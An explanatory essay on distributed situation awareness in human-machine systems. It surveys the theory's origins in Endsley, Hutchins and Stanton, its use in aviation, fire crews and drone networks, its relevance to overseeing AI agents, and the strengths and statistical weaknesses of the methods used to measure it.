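# Distributed situation awareness in human-machine systems and whether it can be maintained with advanced AI

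## What distributed situation awareness means

Distributed situation awareness is a theory from ergonomics, the study of how people work with tools and machines. According to the theory, one person seldom has all the knowledge needed to run a warship, a cockpit or a fire crew. Different people, instruments and computers hold different parts of it, and the work goes well only if each part reaches whoever has to act on it. Researchers first developed the theory for naval control rooms and have since applied it to aviation, energy distribution, road and rail transport and the emergency services. It grew from an older and simpler idea, situation awareness, which means knowing what is going on around you.

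### Awareness in one person

Most researchers still start from the definition of situation awareness that the engineer Mica Endsley gave in 1988. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes its three levels. At level 1, perception, a person notices the facts in the surroundings that bear on the task. At level 2, comprehension, they understand what those facts mean. At level 3, projection, they work out what will happen next.

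For example, a pilot is slowing an MD-80, a mid-sized airliner, before landing at a weight of 122,000 pounds. Perception is reading 230 knots on the airspeed dial and seeing that the needle is falling and the wing is still in its cruising shape. Comprehension is understanding that 227 knots is the lowest speed that leaves a safe margin above the point where a wing in that shape stops producing enough lift. Projection is expecting the aircraft to drop below 227 knots within seconds unless the crew extends the slats, the movable panels on the front edge of the wing. A passenger could read the same dial and have only perception.

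In Endsley's full model, published in 1995, what a person perceives depends on their goals, experience and expectations, the design of the display and the amount of automation. The numbering of the levels suggests that they follow a fixed order, and many readers have taken it that way. Endsley has objected that the model is not linear. *State-of-Science*, a review of the field by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, acknowledges this objection.

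The idea of situation awareness first caught on in aviation, where it seemed to explain accidents. Salas, Prince and colleagues, in *Situation Awareness and Team Performance*, cite a review of more than 200 aviation mishaps in which a lack of situation awareness was the leading cause. They also concede that the term had no agreed definition, which makes such a count somewhat unreliable. The National Academies cite a later analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies, from several fields, in which awareness predicted performance. Still, a crew can understand its position perfectly and fly badly. It can also understand very little while the autopilot flies well, which matters a good deal for automation because good results can hide the fact that the people in charge have lost track of the situation.

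### From one person to a team

By the mid-1990s researchers were asking what situation awareness means for a group, such as the two pilots of an airliner or the twenty people who may staff a control room. Endsley defined a team's awareness as the degree to which every member has the awareness that their own responsibilities require. The National Academies point out that it does not help for one member to have a piece of information if the member who needs it does not. Endsley and Jones separately defined shared awareness as the understanding of the situation that two or more people both need and have in common.

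Salas and colleagues (1995) put more weight on communication between people. In their account, one person's understanding shapes what he or she tells the others, the others interpret it using what they already know, and their replies change the first person's understanding. These exchanges can make up for gaps in any one person's experience. The account explains how a team can know more, or sometimes less, than its members' separate knowledge would suggest.

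Both accounts locate awareness in human minds and treat the instruments as things that people look at. *Is situation awareness all in the mind*, a paper on the different disciplines' views, describes this as the approach of psychology and contrasts it with two others. Engineers tend to place awareness in the world, in the displays and objects that people use. Systems ergonomics places it in the interaction between people and those objects, and the distributed theory comes from this view.

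### The cockpit as the thing that remembers

The systems view builds on a 1995 study of memory, *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, by Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist who had observed more than 100 flights from airline cockpits. An airliner's wing needs a different shape at each stage of slowing down, and the safe speed for each shape varies with the aircraft's weight, so pilots cannot memorize one fixed set of speeds. Hutchins describes what they do instead.

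About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while the workload is still light, the pilot who is not flying reads the aircraft's weight from a display, finds the card for that weight in a booklet, and posts it where both pilots can see it. The pilots then slide four small pointers, called speed bugs, around the rim of each airspeed dial to match the speeds on the card. The crew changes the shape of the wing as the needle comes down towards a bug, so nobody has to recall a number.

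Hutchins thinks it is a mistake to call speed bugs memory aids, as people usually do, because they do not improve the pilots' own memories. The job of remembering now belongs to a larger system of two people, a card and a dial. The *State-of-Science* review goes further and says that pilots questioned by a researcher during the descent would be unable to report the speeds. Hutchins, who had no evidence either way, is more careful. The pilots may well remember some of the speeds, since they read them, say them aloud and check them against each other's dials. His argument requires only that a safe landing does not depend on their remembering.

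Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) later stated the general theory in *Distributed Cognition*, based on two principles. First, a thinking process includes all the elements that take part in it, wherever they are, and its boundary is not automatically drawn around one person. Second, handling objects and talking can be part of the process, as can events inside a brain. They also point out that thinking can spread across people, between people and things, and over time. The cockpit shows all three, since the pilots check each other, the dial does work that memory would otherwise do, and effort in a quiet half hour saves effort in a busy one.

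They also warn designers that replacing the round airspeed dial with a digital strip removed features that nobody had noticed pilots were using. The strip still showed every figure, but pilots had rarely thought of speed as a number. Instead, they had looked at where the needle stood among the bugs, the movable markers around the dial, and the strip made some of this harder to see.

Artman and Garbis extended the argument from memory to awareness. In their 1998 work on teams that operate equipment remotely, they proposed treating the whole system as the thing that is aware. Stanton and colleagues, in the *State-of-Science* review, quote their definition, in which a model of the situation is "partly shared and partly distributed between two or more agents". In this literature, "agents" covers people, instruments and computers, but the word now also names a particular kind of AI system. "Member"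 is a safer word for any person, machine or artefact that belongs to a working system. An artefact is a made object that carries information for the work, such as a speed card, a dial or a handwritten note.

### The gas analyser, the fire-fighter and the commander

In 2006, Stanton, Stewart and colleagues turned this line of thought into a theory of its own in *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems*. They introduce it with the example of a fire crew at a building where a chemical is giving off fumes. One fire-fighter carries a handheld gas analyser.

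The analyser detects the gas, calculates its present level, compares that with a threshold, and displays a warning that prolonged exposure could be hazardous. The fire-fighter reads the meter, concludes that the level is dangerous to them, and sees the need to get out. Outside, the incident commander sees the fire-fighter pause in the doorway, infers that the gas threatens the whole crew, switches to a defensive response and orders everyone back to the vehicles.

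The authors fit each of the three members into Endsley's levels, so even the analyser has entries under perception, comprehension and projection. The example is useful because the members have so little in common. The commander never sees the reading, the analyser contains no information about the crew or the vehicles, and the fire-fighter, as far as the example goes, says nothing. The crew still withdraws in time because each member passes on enough for the next one to do its part.

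Stanton and colleagues draw six propositions from the case:

1. People and machines both hold situation awareness. The authors qualify this at once: artefacts have it "at least in the sense that they are holders of contextually-relevant information". The analyser holds the fact that toxic gas is present.
2. Members have different views of the same scene. For the analyser the scene amounts to a concentration of gas; for the commander it is a crew at risk.
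3. Whether one member's awareness overlaps with another's depends on their goals. The analyser is there to detect gas, the fire-fighter has to judge the danger, and the commander has to choose a response.
4. Members can communicate without words, through behaviour, custom and practice. The pause in the doorway worked as a message. The authors note that newcomers to a system may miss signals of this sort.
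5. Awareness holds a loosely coupled system together. Nothing physical connects the analyser to the commander. What connects them is that each holds something about the same toxic gas.
6. One member can make up for a loss of awareness in another. A fire-fighter who has not noticed the fumes can learn of them from the analyser, from a colleague or from the commander.

The paper is slightly inconsistent on the third proposition. It first attributes all three of Endsley's levels to every member, then suggests that the analyser might only perceive, while the fire-fighter comprehends and the commander projects. The second reading is easier to accept for a simple instrument, and it leaves understanding to people. The first proposition has been the most controversial, and the dispute over whether a machine can be aware of anything belongs in the discussion of how awareness passes between members.

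The formal definition of distributed situation awareness is "activated knowledge for a specific task within a system". Knowledge is "activated" when it is in use for the current task. A system always holds far more knowledge than it is using, and the part in use changes as the work progresses. The same researchers studied the operations room of a Royal Navy frigate in a shore-based simulator and mapped 64 items of knowledge as a network. Intelligence reports were central only while the crew was planning, whereas the enemy's intent was also central when the crew allocated weapons, engaged targets, reassessed the results and positioned the ship.

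Under this definition, nobody has to know everything. Its proponents think trying to would do harm, since extra messages take time and can draw attention to the wrong things. The members need different pictures of the situation that fit together, which the literature calls compatible awareness. They also need some idea of who knows what, so they can tell where to ask. Stanton and colleagues suggest this meta-awareness may be the most accurate description of distributed awareness.

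Less of this is empirical finding than the numbered propositions suggest. The fire-fighting case is an illustration, and the propositions were offered as foundations for a theory that still needed supporting evidence. The first proposition is close to a choice of definition, since a gas analyser has some awareness if holding relevant information counts as awareness. The sixth could be tested by watching crews and recording how often one member catches what another has missed. At this stage, the theory is mainly useful for guiding investigations. After an accident, an investigator who thinks only of individuals will ask what the pilot failed to notice, while one who considers the whole system will also ask where the missing information was at the time and why it stayed there.

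### The question that AI agents raise

In *Distributed situation awareness*, Salmon and Plant (2022) argue that the theory, controversial when it appeared, has become more relevant as technology advances, partly because of artificial intelligence. This is a supporter's judgement, since Salmon co-wrote the 2006 paper and the article is a tribute to Stanton's work. But the kind of machine now joining working systems does pose a new difficulty for the theory.

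An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as code, files or a web browser. Present AI agents take an instruction in ordinary language, such as to find and repair a fault in a large program, and then work largely by themselves. They search files, write and run code, read the results, revise their plan and finally report what they did. The operator is the person responsible for directing or overseeing the machine. The term is familiar for pilots and control-room workers, but it now applies equally to software developers. An operator may check on an AI agent only occasionally and may have several running at once.

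The National Academies hold that people cannot oversee an AI system effectively unless they are aware of its status, its current and likely future performance, and the information it has. They based this mostly on research on earlier automation. In 2022, they could still describe machine-learning AI as generally doing simple parts of tasks, such as sorting images into categories.

A gas analyser is easier to work with than an AI agent. It measures one thing and compares it with one threshold, and a fire-fighter who knows this understands everything the analyser contributes. An AI agent chooses what to examine, what to do about it and what to report. Much of what its operator would want to know, such as why it dropped one approach for another or what it will do next, does not appear on any display.

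The fire-fighting example also shows what the operator would need. The commander's order came in time, but several things could have gone wrong. The analyser might have had no sensor for that gas. The fire-fighter might not have paused, or the commander might have been looking the other way. The warning might have come after the crew was already ill. A faulty sensor might have given a false reading, or the commander might have mistaken the pause for tiredness. A picture is therefore adequate when the needed fact is held somewhere in the system, reaches the person who must act, arrives in time, and is true and usable. Can the people responsible for a highly capable AI system maintain such a picture of what the system is doing and why?

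## How awareness passes between people and machines

The fire crew withdrew because a gas meter reading led, in two steps, to an order from a commander who never saw the reading. Explaining such a chain requires an account of how a person notices things, which the theory of distributed situation awareness borrows from psychology. It also requires an account of how one member's knowledge changes what another member does. Proponents of the theory call each such exchange a transaction.

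### Why people see what they expect

A schema is a person's knowledge, built up from experience, of how a certain kind of situation usually goes. In 1976 the psychologist Ulric Neisser described perception as a cycle in which a person's schema directs where they look and what they expect to find. What they find then changes the schema, which directs where they look next. For example, a driver approaching a familiar junction looks right because cars usually come from the right, sees a cyclist, and starts looking for more cyclists.

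Stanton and colleagues' *State-of-Science* review names this cycle as one of the foundations of the distributed theory. Smith and Hancock had already brought it into the study of situation awareness in 1995, when they argued that awareness arises in the interaction between a person and the world and does not lie wholly in either. The theory's proponents use two terms from biology to describe what happens in the person. The genotype schema is general knowledge from many past situations, and the phenotype schema is the part of that knowledge that the present task activates.

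Good schemas save effort. An experienced driver on a familiar road can manage with very few glances, and Stanton and colleagues cite evidence that the better people understand a situation, the more economical their mental picture of it becomes. But schemas can also lead people to trust their expectations over the evidence. Stanton and colleagues give the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 as an example. Ice blocked the three tubes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilot at the controls put the aircraft into a climb, after which it stalled and fell into the ocean. Loud airflow and shaking normally mean that an aircraft is flying too fast, and climbing slows it down. The pilot may therefore have acted on a schema for excessive speed, having no well-developed schema for suddenly taking over from the autopilot. The review calls this one plausible explanation. It is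 hard to confirm, because an investigator can usually find some schema that fits what a person did.

### What happens in a transaction

Stanton and colleagues define a transaction as an interaction that changes the awareness of both members. Their example is an instruction from air traffic control. If a controller tells a crew to descend to 8,000 feet, the pilot flying treats the instruction as a change to the aircraft's path, while the monitoring pilot treats it as a figure to repeat back and then check against the altimeter. The controller hears the figure repeated and learns that the crew has it. Each person learns something different from the same instruction, which is why the theory's proponents speak of exchanging awareness and are wary of the word "sharing".

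Transactions also take place between people and artefacts, and between artefacts. The frozen tubes on flight 447 sent false readings to the aircraft's other systems, so the trouble began with a transaction between artefacts. Stanton and colleagues therefore accept that transactions can degrade a system's awareness as well as maintain or extend it.

The definition suits people better than instruments, because reading a dial changes only the reader. Moving a speed bug or typing an instruction to an AI agent does change both the person and the machine.

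Team members need to pass on what the facts mean for the team's goals and what is likely to happen next, as well as the facts. Endsley and Robertson drew this conclusion from aircraft maintenance teams, as Salmon, Stanton and colleagues (2007) report in *What Really Is Going on?*. A mechanic who writes "replaced left pump seal" in the log passes on less than one who adds that the seal has now failed twice in a month and the pump itself is probably worn.

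### Pictures that fit together

Salmon and colleagues think the idea of shared awareness oversimplifies teamwork. They compare a team to a machine in which each cog has to connect with the cogs next to it, but not with all the others. In their view, compatible awareness makes a team cohesive, and people share goals and understanding only as far as their own tasks require.

During a landing, the pilots know the order in which to extend the slats and flaps because it is the same on every approach, while the speed bugs mark the speeds. Neither is useful without the other. Stanton and colleagues describe a similar division in partly automated cars, where the driver understands far more about what other drivers want and may do next, while the automation measures distances and closing speeds more accurately.

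In *Distributed situation awareness in an Airborne Warning and Control System*, Stewart, Stanton and colleagues applied the theory to the Boeing E-3D Sentry, a radar aircraft whose crew watches the airspace and directs other aircraft. In their account, each person and device holds its own component of awareness, which may differ greatly from the others but still be compatible with them. A description of a working crew can show that people manage with different pictures of the situation, but not whether they would do better or worse if they shared more of the same picture.

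Unlike cogs, which keep fitting once they are cut to match, two people's pictures of the situation can drift apart during the work while each still seems sensible to its owner. A researcher also risks circular reasoning by calling the members' pictures compatible because the job went well, or incompatible because it went badly. To avoid this, someone has to say in advance which facts each member needs from the others.

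Even compatible pictures of a situation overlap somewhere. The fire commander could understand the fire-fighter's pause only because both knew what it means when a fire-fighter stops in a doorway. An older proposal, which Salmon and colleagues attribute to Wellens (1993), is that a team needs enough overlap to coordinate and enough separation for each member to take in information of their own. This probably describes good practice better than the cog metaphor does.

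### Knowing who knows what

Under the theory, members can do without knowing everything only if they have meta-awareness and so know where to ask. Formal logic makes the need for this clearer. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (2013) applies the logic of knowledge to operators and automation, and distinguishes several meanings of "the group knows". It can mean that every member knows the fact. It can also mean that the fact is common knowledge, so everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Or it can mean only that the group has distributed knowledge of the fact, which members could work out by pooling everything they knew.

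Suppose one engineer knows that valve 7 is shut, and another knows that the pump overheats whenever valve 7 is shut. Together they have distributed knowledge that the pump will overheat, but neither knows it, so neither has any reason to raise the alarm. A fact can therefore be "in the system" in a very weak sense. The first engineer could save the pump by telling the second that valve 7 is shut, but would have to know that the valve matters to the second.

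The same paper discusses when a machine needs to know what a person knows. The need seems clear for robots used in search and rescue, physical therapy and personal assistance. It seems at least as strong for an AI agent, which could use a record of what its operator has already seen to decide what to report.

Meta-awareness also matters to the claim that one member can make up for a gap in another's awareness. Somebody has to hold the missing fact, or be able to get it, and somebody has to notice that it is missing. Airline crews arrange for both. The two pilots do different jobs, but as Stanton and colleagues point out, both usually listen to the air traffic channel, and they brief and cross-check each other. A system that gave each fact to only one member would have no backup if that member missed it. The idea that members seldom need to share awareness is therefore in tension with the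 idea that they can cover for one another, and the theory doesn't specify how much overlap is enough.

### Experiments on sharing

Experiments have had mixed results. In 2000 CNA, an American research organisation that works for the navy, reported on six teams of four people. Each team played six games, which combined three types of communication with two tools for displaying a shared picture. The teams played the games in different orders so that practice would not distort the comparison. The researchers judged the shared picture by the players' recommendations and how far these overlapped across the team. Communication and the display tools both had statistically significant effects on shared awareness. Because agreement was part of the measure, designers can use this result to help people share a picture, but not to judge whether sharing one makes a team perform better.

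In *A comparison of shared and distributed situation awareness in teams*, Kitchin and Baber (2016) asked teams to pick out a "rogue" vehicle in road traffic. In one version of the task, all the members saw the same information in the same format, and in the other, each member had a different view of the situation. They found that teams were less accurate when their members had different views, and that communication between the members did not change this.

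On its face, this counts against the claim that sharing is unnecessary. That talking did not help is a particular problem, because the theory relies on transactions to make separate pictures work. But everyone in a rogue-vehicle team is making the same judgement, so splitting the view may leave each person with less of the evidence that all of them need. The claim about compatible pictures mainly concerns systems whose parts have different jobs, as the gas analyser, the fire-fighter and the commander did. A different view may also just be harder to interpret, and the drop in accuracy is consistent with both explanations. Still, the experiment undermines the loose version of the claim, that different views do not harm a team's performance as long as its members can talk.

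Kitchin and Baber then built a computer simulation of the teams so they could vary the members' characteristics. The simulated members' expertise affected their communication as well as their accuracy. This may partly explain why talking is not a reliable remedy. People can pass on the right detail only if they know enough to see which part of their own view matters to somebody else.

Three years later, Kitchin (2019) found nearly the opposite in *Modelling the dynamics of team situation awareness*, which combined simulations with analysis of team members' communication. Not everyone needed the same information when the team made its key decisions, and teams performed better and more accurately when they did not share information than when they concentrated on sharing it. Members who felt confident in what they knew worked alone until they could get no further, and then worked as a team.

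The two results may be reconcilable if we separate what people can see from how much effort they put into telling each other about it. The rogue-vehicle experiment changed what each member could see, while the later work compared teams by how widely they passed information round. A team could lose accuracy because its members lack evidence for their own decisions, or because they spend time on messages that the receivers do not need. If this conjecture is right, designers should give each member the evidence their own decisions depend on and let them ask for the rest. Kitchin's teams did something like this unprompted, but members decided when to ask by how confident they felt, and people can feel confident because they do not know what they are missing.

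### The theory as a network of probabilities

Terms such as "compatible" and "degraded" are hard to test because they have no units. Yusuf and Baber (2022), in *Formalizing Distributed Situation Awareness in Multi-Agent Networks*, proposed defining distributed awareness with a Bayesian belief network, a diagram in which each node represents something uncertain, such as whether there is a fire, and has a probability for each possible state. Arrows show which nodes affect which. A table at each node gives its probabilities for every combination of states in the nodes that feed into it.

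In *Managing Distributed Situation Awareness in a Team of Agents*, Yusuf (2022) works through an example in which drones watch for forest fires. The drones carry different sensors and report to a "picture compiler", a team member that combines their reports. A simplified network needs only nodes for fire, fuel and spread. In the table for the spread node, fire spreads if both fire and fuel are present, and otherwise does not.

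Before any report arrives, the probability of fire is 0.5, because the node has two possible states and no evidence for either. Each time an unreliable sensor reports fire, the network applies this rule:

new probability = (old probability × n + 1) ÷ (n + 1)

Here n is the number of reports so far, counting the starting guess as one. The first report of fire gives (0.5 × 1 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.75. The second gives (0.75 × 2 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.83. A reliable source, such as an experienced human lookout, moves the probability quickly to 1.

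Now suppose the probability of fuel is 0.8, independently of the fire. The probability that the fire will spread starts at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, then rises to 0.60 and 0.67 as the two reports come in. No drone reported that the fire would spread, and the probability comes only from combining what different drones sent to the network. This gives a fairly exact meaning to the idea that awareness is a property of the system.

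The method also preserves disagreement between reports. Yusuf gives wind speed five possible states, from very low to very high, each starting at 0.2. A report of low wind raises "low" to 0.6. If the next report is of high wind, "low" and "high" both end up at 0.4, so a person looking at the network can see that the evidence conflicts.

Transactions have a counterpart in the network. When the member that detects fires passes its information to the member that plans the evacuation, the receiver revises the weights to suit its own goal, because fuel matters a great deal when forecasting how the fire will spread but less when planning an evacuation along open roads. *Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust* (2023) extends the approach to something like meta-awareness by including beliefs about teammates' reputations and probable goals in each member's partial view. A teammate's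 record helps predict whether it can do a given task.

The update rule is cruder than the network's name suggests. It is a running average and doesn't include the sensor's error rate, which Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, requires. For a sensor that is right three times out of four, whether or not there is a fire, two independent reports of fire would raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 0.90. Yusuf deals with reliability separately, using weights based on experts' judgements. Either method goes wrong when the reports share a fault. Cameras can mistake other things for fire, especially by day, and a camera that mistakes a sunlit rock for flames on one pass will probably do so on the next.

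Yusuf also assumes that people know in advance roughly what kinds of thing matter. A network with no node for smoke cannot use a report of smoke. Yusuf and Baber considered their method in terms of perception, which they took to be the conversion of sensor readings into beliefs, and projection, which they took to be prediction and the estimation of missing values. They did not include comprehension, Endsley's middle level, which is what people mainly doubt a machine can have.

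### Whether a machine can be aware

In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley reviewed the criticisms of her model and attributed them to misunderstandings. She also argued that the distributed theory confuses sources of awareness, such as displays, computers and reports, with awareness itself. By her definition, information that the decision maker has not taken in is not situation awareness, even if it is readily available. Nor did she count operators' reminders and working methods as awareness, although they help operators maintain it. She allowed that an artefact could have awareness only if it were "a cognizant and independent decision maker".

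Endsley also had a practical worry that if awareness belongs to the system, the system seems to have enough of it whenever it contains the needed information, even if the person who has to act has never seen that information.

Supporters of the distributed theory set a higher standard than that. Stanton and colleagues write that the key is to connect the members' views so that appropriate information gets to the right member at the right time. By this standard, the system on flight 447 had lost awareness even though a network of information still existed, because key members were using incompatible parts of it. They also argue that it seems odd to say pilots have poor awareness because they cannot recite the landing speeds, when the speed bugs mark those speeds correctly. Endsley could answer that the pilots know where to look and understand what they see there, and that this knowledge and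 understanding is their awareness. The two sides would then disagree mostly about whether to call the bugs part of the awareness.

Researchers disagree more seriously about blame. *Broken components versus broken systems* (2015), a reply to the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, argues that systems, not people, lose situation awareness. This matters outside academia because at least one operator has gone to prison after prosecutors argued that he had failed in a duty to maintain situation awareness. An investigator who looks at the whole system is less likely to blame only the last person who touched the controls. But this approach can also make it hard to hold anyone accountable, including whoever chose the equipment.

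In a 2017 review, Stanton and colleagues, including Salas from the team tradition, try to settle the dispute by matching the model to the problem. A model of one person's awareness works well for a stable task with an agreed procedure, such as a pilot's preflight checks. They recommend the systems model when many people and machines carry out a changeable task together.

This is sensible advice about method, but it leaves open whether a device can be aware. It is also not quite neutral, because the authors think that more systemic models can handle more kinds of problem. In their own comparison of the models, they note that the systems model omits how individuals process information internally. An investigator who used only that model would have trouble explaining why an operator misread a correct display.

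The dispute can affect how designers prepare for failures. A relief valve, for example, opens by itself when the pressure in a tank gets too high. In Endsley's terms, the valve is aware of nothing and the people in the control room may be unaware of the pressure too, yet the plant is safe. In the terms of the distributed theory, the system was aware of the pressure. Both theories call for the same valve, and the difference between them matters only when it sticks. A designer who thinks that machines merely hold information will have asked early on what the operators could see, and will probably have fitted a gauge and an alarm, while a designer who was satisfied that the system was aware might have left both out.

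Endsley's caution therefore seems right wherever a person may have to step in, but it causes problems if designers apply it carelessly. Her definition of team awareness covers only what each person's responsibilities require. A designer who forgot this could treat everything a person does not know as a gap in awareness, and fill the fire commander's screen with gas concentrations.

If a machine only holds information, somebody must be able to retrieve and understand it, and people remain responsible for acting on it. The distributed theory is consistent with this. Its founders' qualified claim about artefacts commits them only to the view that machines hold information, which is enough to trace where a fact went.

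AI agents make Endsley's exception harder to ignore. A gas analyser is plainly not an independent decision maker. An AI agent comes much closer to that part of her description, and people disagree about whether it is cognizant. The operator does not have to settle this, because even if an AI agent does understand its situation, that understanding helps the operator only once some of it is communicated, as with a human colleague.

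### The four conditions of an adequate picture

Both camps could accept the test of an adequate picture because it avoids the word "awareness" and requires only that a fact be held, be delivered, arrive in time, and be true and usable. These conditions follow from the parts of the theory, and the forest-fire drones show how each can fail.

A system can activate knowledge of a fact only if some member already holds that fact. This condition is not met if no drone has flown over the valley, or if the drone that did had no heat sensor. It is only partly met if the fact exists in pieces that nobody has put together, as with the two engineers and the pump.

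A fact that one member holds helps another only if it is passed on through one or more transactions. The drone has to report to the picture compiler, and the picture compiler has to report to whoever decides on the evacuation. This part of the test incorporates Endsley's objection, because it is not enough for information to be somewhere in the system. When a machine acts by itself, the person who must act is whoever would have to stop it or take over.

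A situation keeps changing while information about it is being passed on. Yusuf cites a requirement that someone interpret information about a fire within five minutes of its detection. An accurate report that takes half an hour may arrive too late to guide the response. The acceptable delay depends on how long the person needs to respond, so a delay that is harmless in one task can be fatal in another.

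Truth is a separate matter because transactions can carry errors as easily as facts, as they did when the tubes froze on flight 447. Whether a message is usable depends on the perceptual cycle, since receivers interpret it through the schemas they already have. One of Yusuf's examples treats a temperature above 89°C as a sign of fire. A message that sensor 4 has read 91°C could be true, prompt and correctly addressed, and still mean nothing to someone choosing which road to close. A false report that is easy to use can do more harm, because people will act on it.

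The conditions can also conflict. Checking that a report is true takes time, and sending every report to everyone makes each one harder to use. The operator may also be unable to tell when a condition has failed. If no drone has reported a fire in a valley, there may be no fire, no drone overhead, a broken radio link, or a report waiting in a queue. The screen looks the same in every case, and the operator can tell the cases apart only by knowing what each drone can detect and when it last made contact.

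## Measuring what each person knows

Asking a person is the simplest way to find out whether a fact they need has reached them. Many measures of situation awareness do this, while others have people judge their own awareness or record signals from the body. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, identifies 38 tools. Nearly all of them test individuals or combine individuals' scores for a team, whereas network methods follow knowledge through a whole system.

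### Stopping the work to ask

The best-tested method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, which Endsley introduced in 1988. It usually needs a simulator and always needs a lot of preparation. As Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023) explain in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, researchers first interview experts about an operator's goals, the decisions each goal involves and the information each decision requires. They then turn these requirements into questions. An air traffic controller might have to say where each aircraft is (perception), which aircraft have strayed from their assigned routes (comprehension), and which two will pass too close together if nobody acts (projection).

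The researchers freeze the simulation at moments the controller cannot predict, blank the screens, ask the questions and then resume the simulation. They check the answers against what was happening in the simulation, and the score is the percentage correct. Scoring each level separately is better, because a controller who can locate every aircraft but foresees no conflicts could still get a good total score.

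Endsley (2021) reviewed 243 studies in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, comparing how often each method detected a difference in awareness that researchers expected, such as between an old display and a new one. SAGAT did so in 94% of the studies that followed the intended procedure. The figure fell to about 86% when she included studies that took shortcuts, such as asking questions only at the end. Endsley invented SAGAT, and much of the evidence for it comes from her own reviews, although these summarise experiments by many other people.

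Endsley's review includes 11 studies that checked whether freezing a task harms performance, and none found that it did. The researchers Sarter and Woods object that a question can itself change what a person knows. A controller who has just been asked about fuel may start watching fuel, and this could happen without harming performance. Most SAGAT results come from simulators because nobody can freeze a real aircraft.

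Because the screens are blank, SAGAT tests only what a person can report without looking, which lowers the scores of pilots who rely on speed bugs for their landing speeds. Endsley found no relation between SAGAT scores and working memory, which suggests that the scores do not simply reflect how good a person's memory is. But they still don't measure whether a person knows where to look.

### Asking while the work continues

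The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the screens on while the operator answers questions. A signal indicates that a question is waiting, and the operator accepts it when the work allows. Researchers then measure how long a correct answer takes. A controller who already knows which of two aircraft is lower answers at once, one who knows where to find the altitudes takes a little longer, and one who has lost track has to search. SPAM fits the distributed theory better than SAGAT does because its response times partly reflect meta-awareness.

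In Endsley's review, SPAM detected the expected difference in only 64% of studies, and it worsened performance or raised workload in 6 of the 15 studies that checked for side effects. A slow answer may also mean that the operator is busy rather than unaware of the situation. Letting people postpone questions further biases the results, because they tend to answer in quiet moments, when their awareness is probably at its best. The method may therefore miss the periods when an operator is overwhelmed.

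### Asking people to rate themselves

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, needs neither a simulator nor an answer key. After the task, people rate how well they understood the situation, how much attention it demanded and how much attention they had to give. In the usual scoring, the researcher calculates:

SART score = understanding − (demand − supply)

Suppose an operator rates understanding at 5, demand at 6 and supply at 4 on a seven-point scale. The SART score is 5 − (6 − 4) = 3. On a quieter day, the same operator changes only the demand rating, to 2, and the score rises to 7 even though reported understanding is the same. This is why, as Green and colleagues note, critics often say that SART largely measures mental workload.

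SART doesn't disturb the task because people fill it in afterwards, but by then they know how the task turned out. People who did well tend to rate their awareness higher, even if they succeeded without understanding much.

A more basic problem is that people judge their own awareness poorly. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Endsley statistically pooled results from 37 studies to compare self-ratings with objective tests. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), she called the result a "very poor correlation". A few of the studies found moderate correlations between SART and objective tests, but most found no significant relation. Endsley attributes people's poor self-judgment partly to their getting little feedback on their awareness and not knowing what information they are missing.

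In one experiment, people answered factual questions and rated their confidence in each answer. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that higher SART scores went with greater confidence but less accurate answers. A single experiment cannot establish a general pattern, but the result fits Endsley's view that self-ratings mostly record confidence. Confidence is still worth measuring alongside a test, because people who are sure of a wrong answer are unlikely to check it.

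### Signals from the body

Physiological measures require no questions. An eye tracker records where a person looks, for how long and in what order, and researchers count the looks at each part of a display. Electrodes on the scalp record electrical activity in the brain (an electroencephalogram, or EEG), while other sensors measure heart activity or the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating. These recordings are continuous, so researchers can see a change within seconds of an event, which they can't do with a questionnaire or an occasional freeze.

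Physiological signals can't be scored as right or wrong, so researchers have to test whether they rise and fall with a direct measure of awareness. Sekkati, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological sensing for situational awareness*, conclude that eye movements are most reliably linked to direct measures. The evidence on EEG is promising but limited, and heart and skin signals also respond to workload and stress. Many of the studies are small, some with fewer than 20 participants.

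Even eye movements are not consistently linked to situation awareness. Zhang, Yang and colleagues, in *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, reviewed ten studies that compared eye tracking with SAGAT or a variant of it. Four found a significant correlation for at least one eye measure. Since eye trackers produce many measures, some of these correlations could be due to chance.

An eye tracker can show that an operator never looked at a warning, which is useful evidence that the operator did not see it. If the operator did look, the tracker cannot show whether they understood the warning, because a long look may mean careful reading or a wandering mind. Trackers also need calibrating for each person, work less reliably in changing light and can be uncomfortable with glasses. Software might one day estimate comprehension from several signals at once, but its developers would need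 many examples of people whose comprehension they already knew, and the usual way to get those is to ask people questions.

### Whether the scores predict performance

If situation awareness matters as much as its proponents think, people who score well on these tests should also perform well. Endsley's 2021 review seemed to confirm this, reporting average correlations with performance of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

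Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, found that these averages left out every result that was not statistically significant or close to it. The typical study had 24 participants. At that size, only a fairly large correlation reaches significance, so discarding the rest guarantees a high average. When they included all 241 results reported in 38 of the same papers, the mean correlation across the measures fell from 0.46 to 0.29.

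Endsley had also given a paper full marks for predicting performance if it contained at least one significant result. Bakdash and colleagues show how easy that is. If the true correlation is 0.29, a single test on 24 people has a 41% chance of being significant. For a paper with three independent tests, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.41)³ = 0.79

So nearly four papers in five would get full marks, and the proportion would rise as researchers ran more tests. They suspect a similar problem in Endsley's sensitivity figures, which would include the 94% for SAGAT, but they did not recalculate them.

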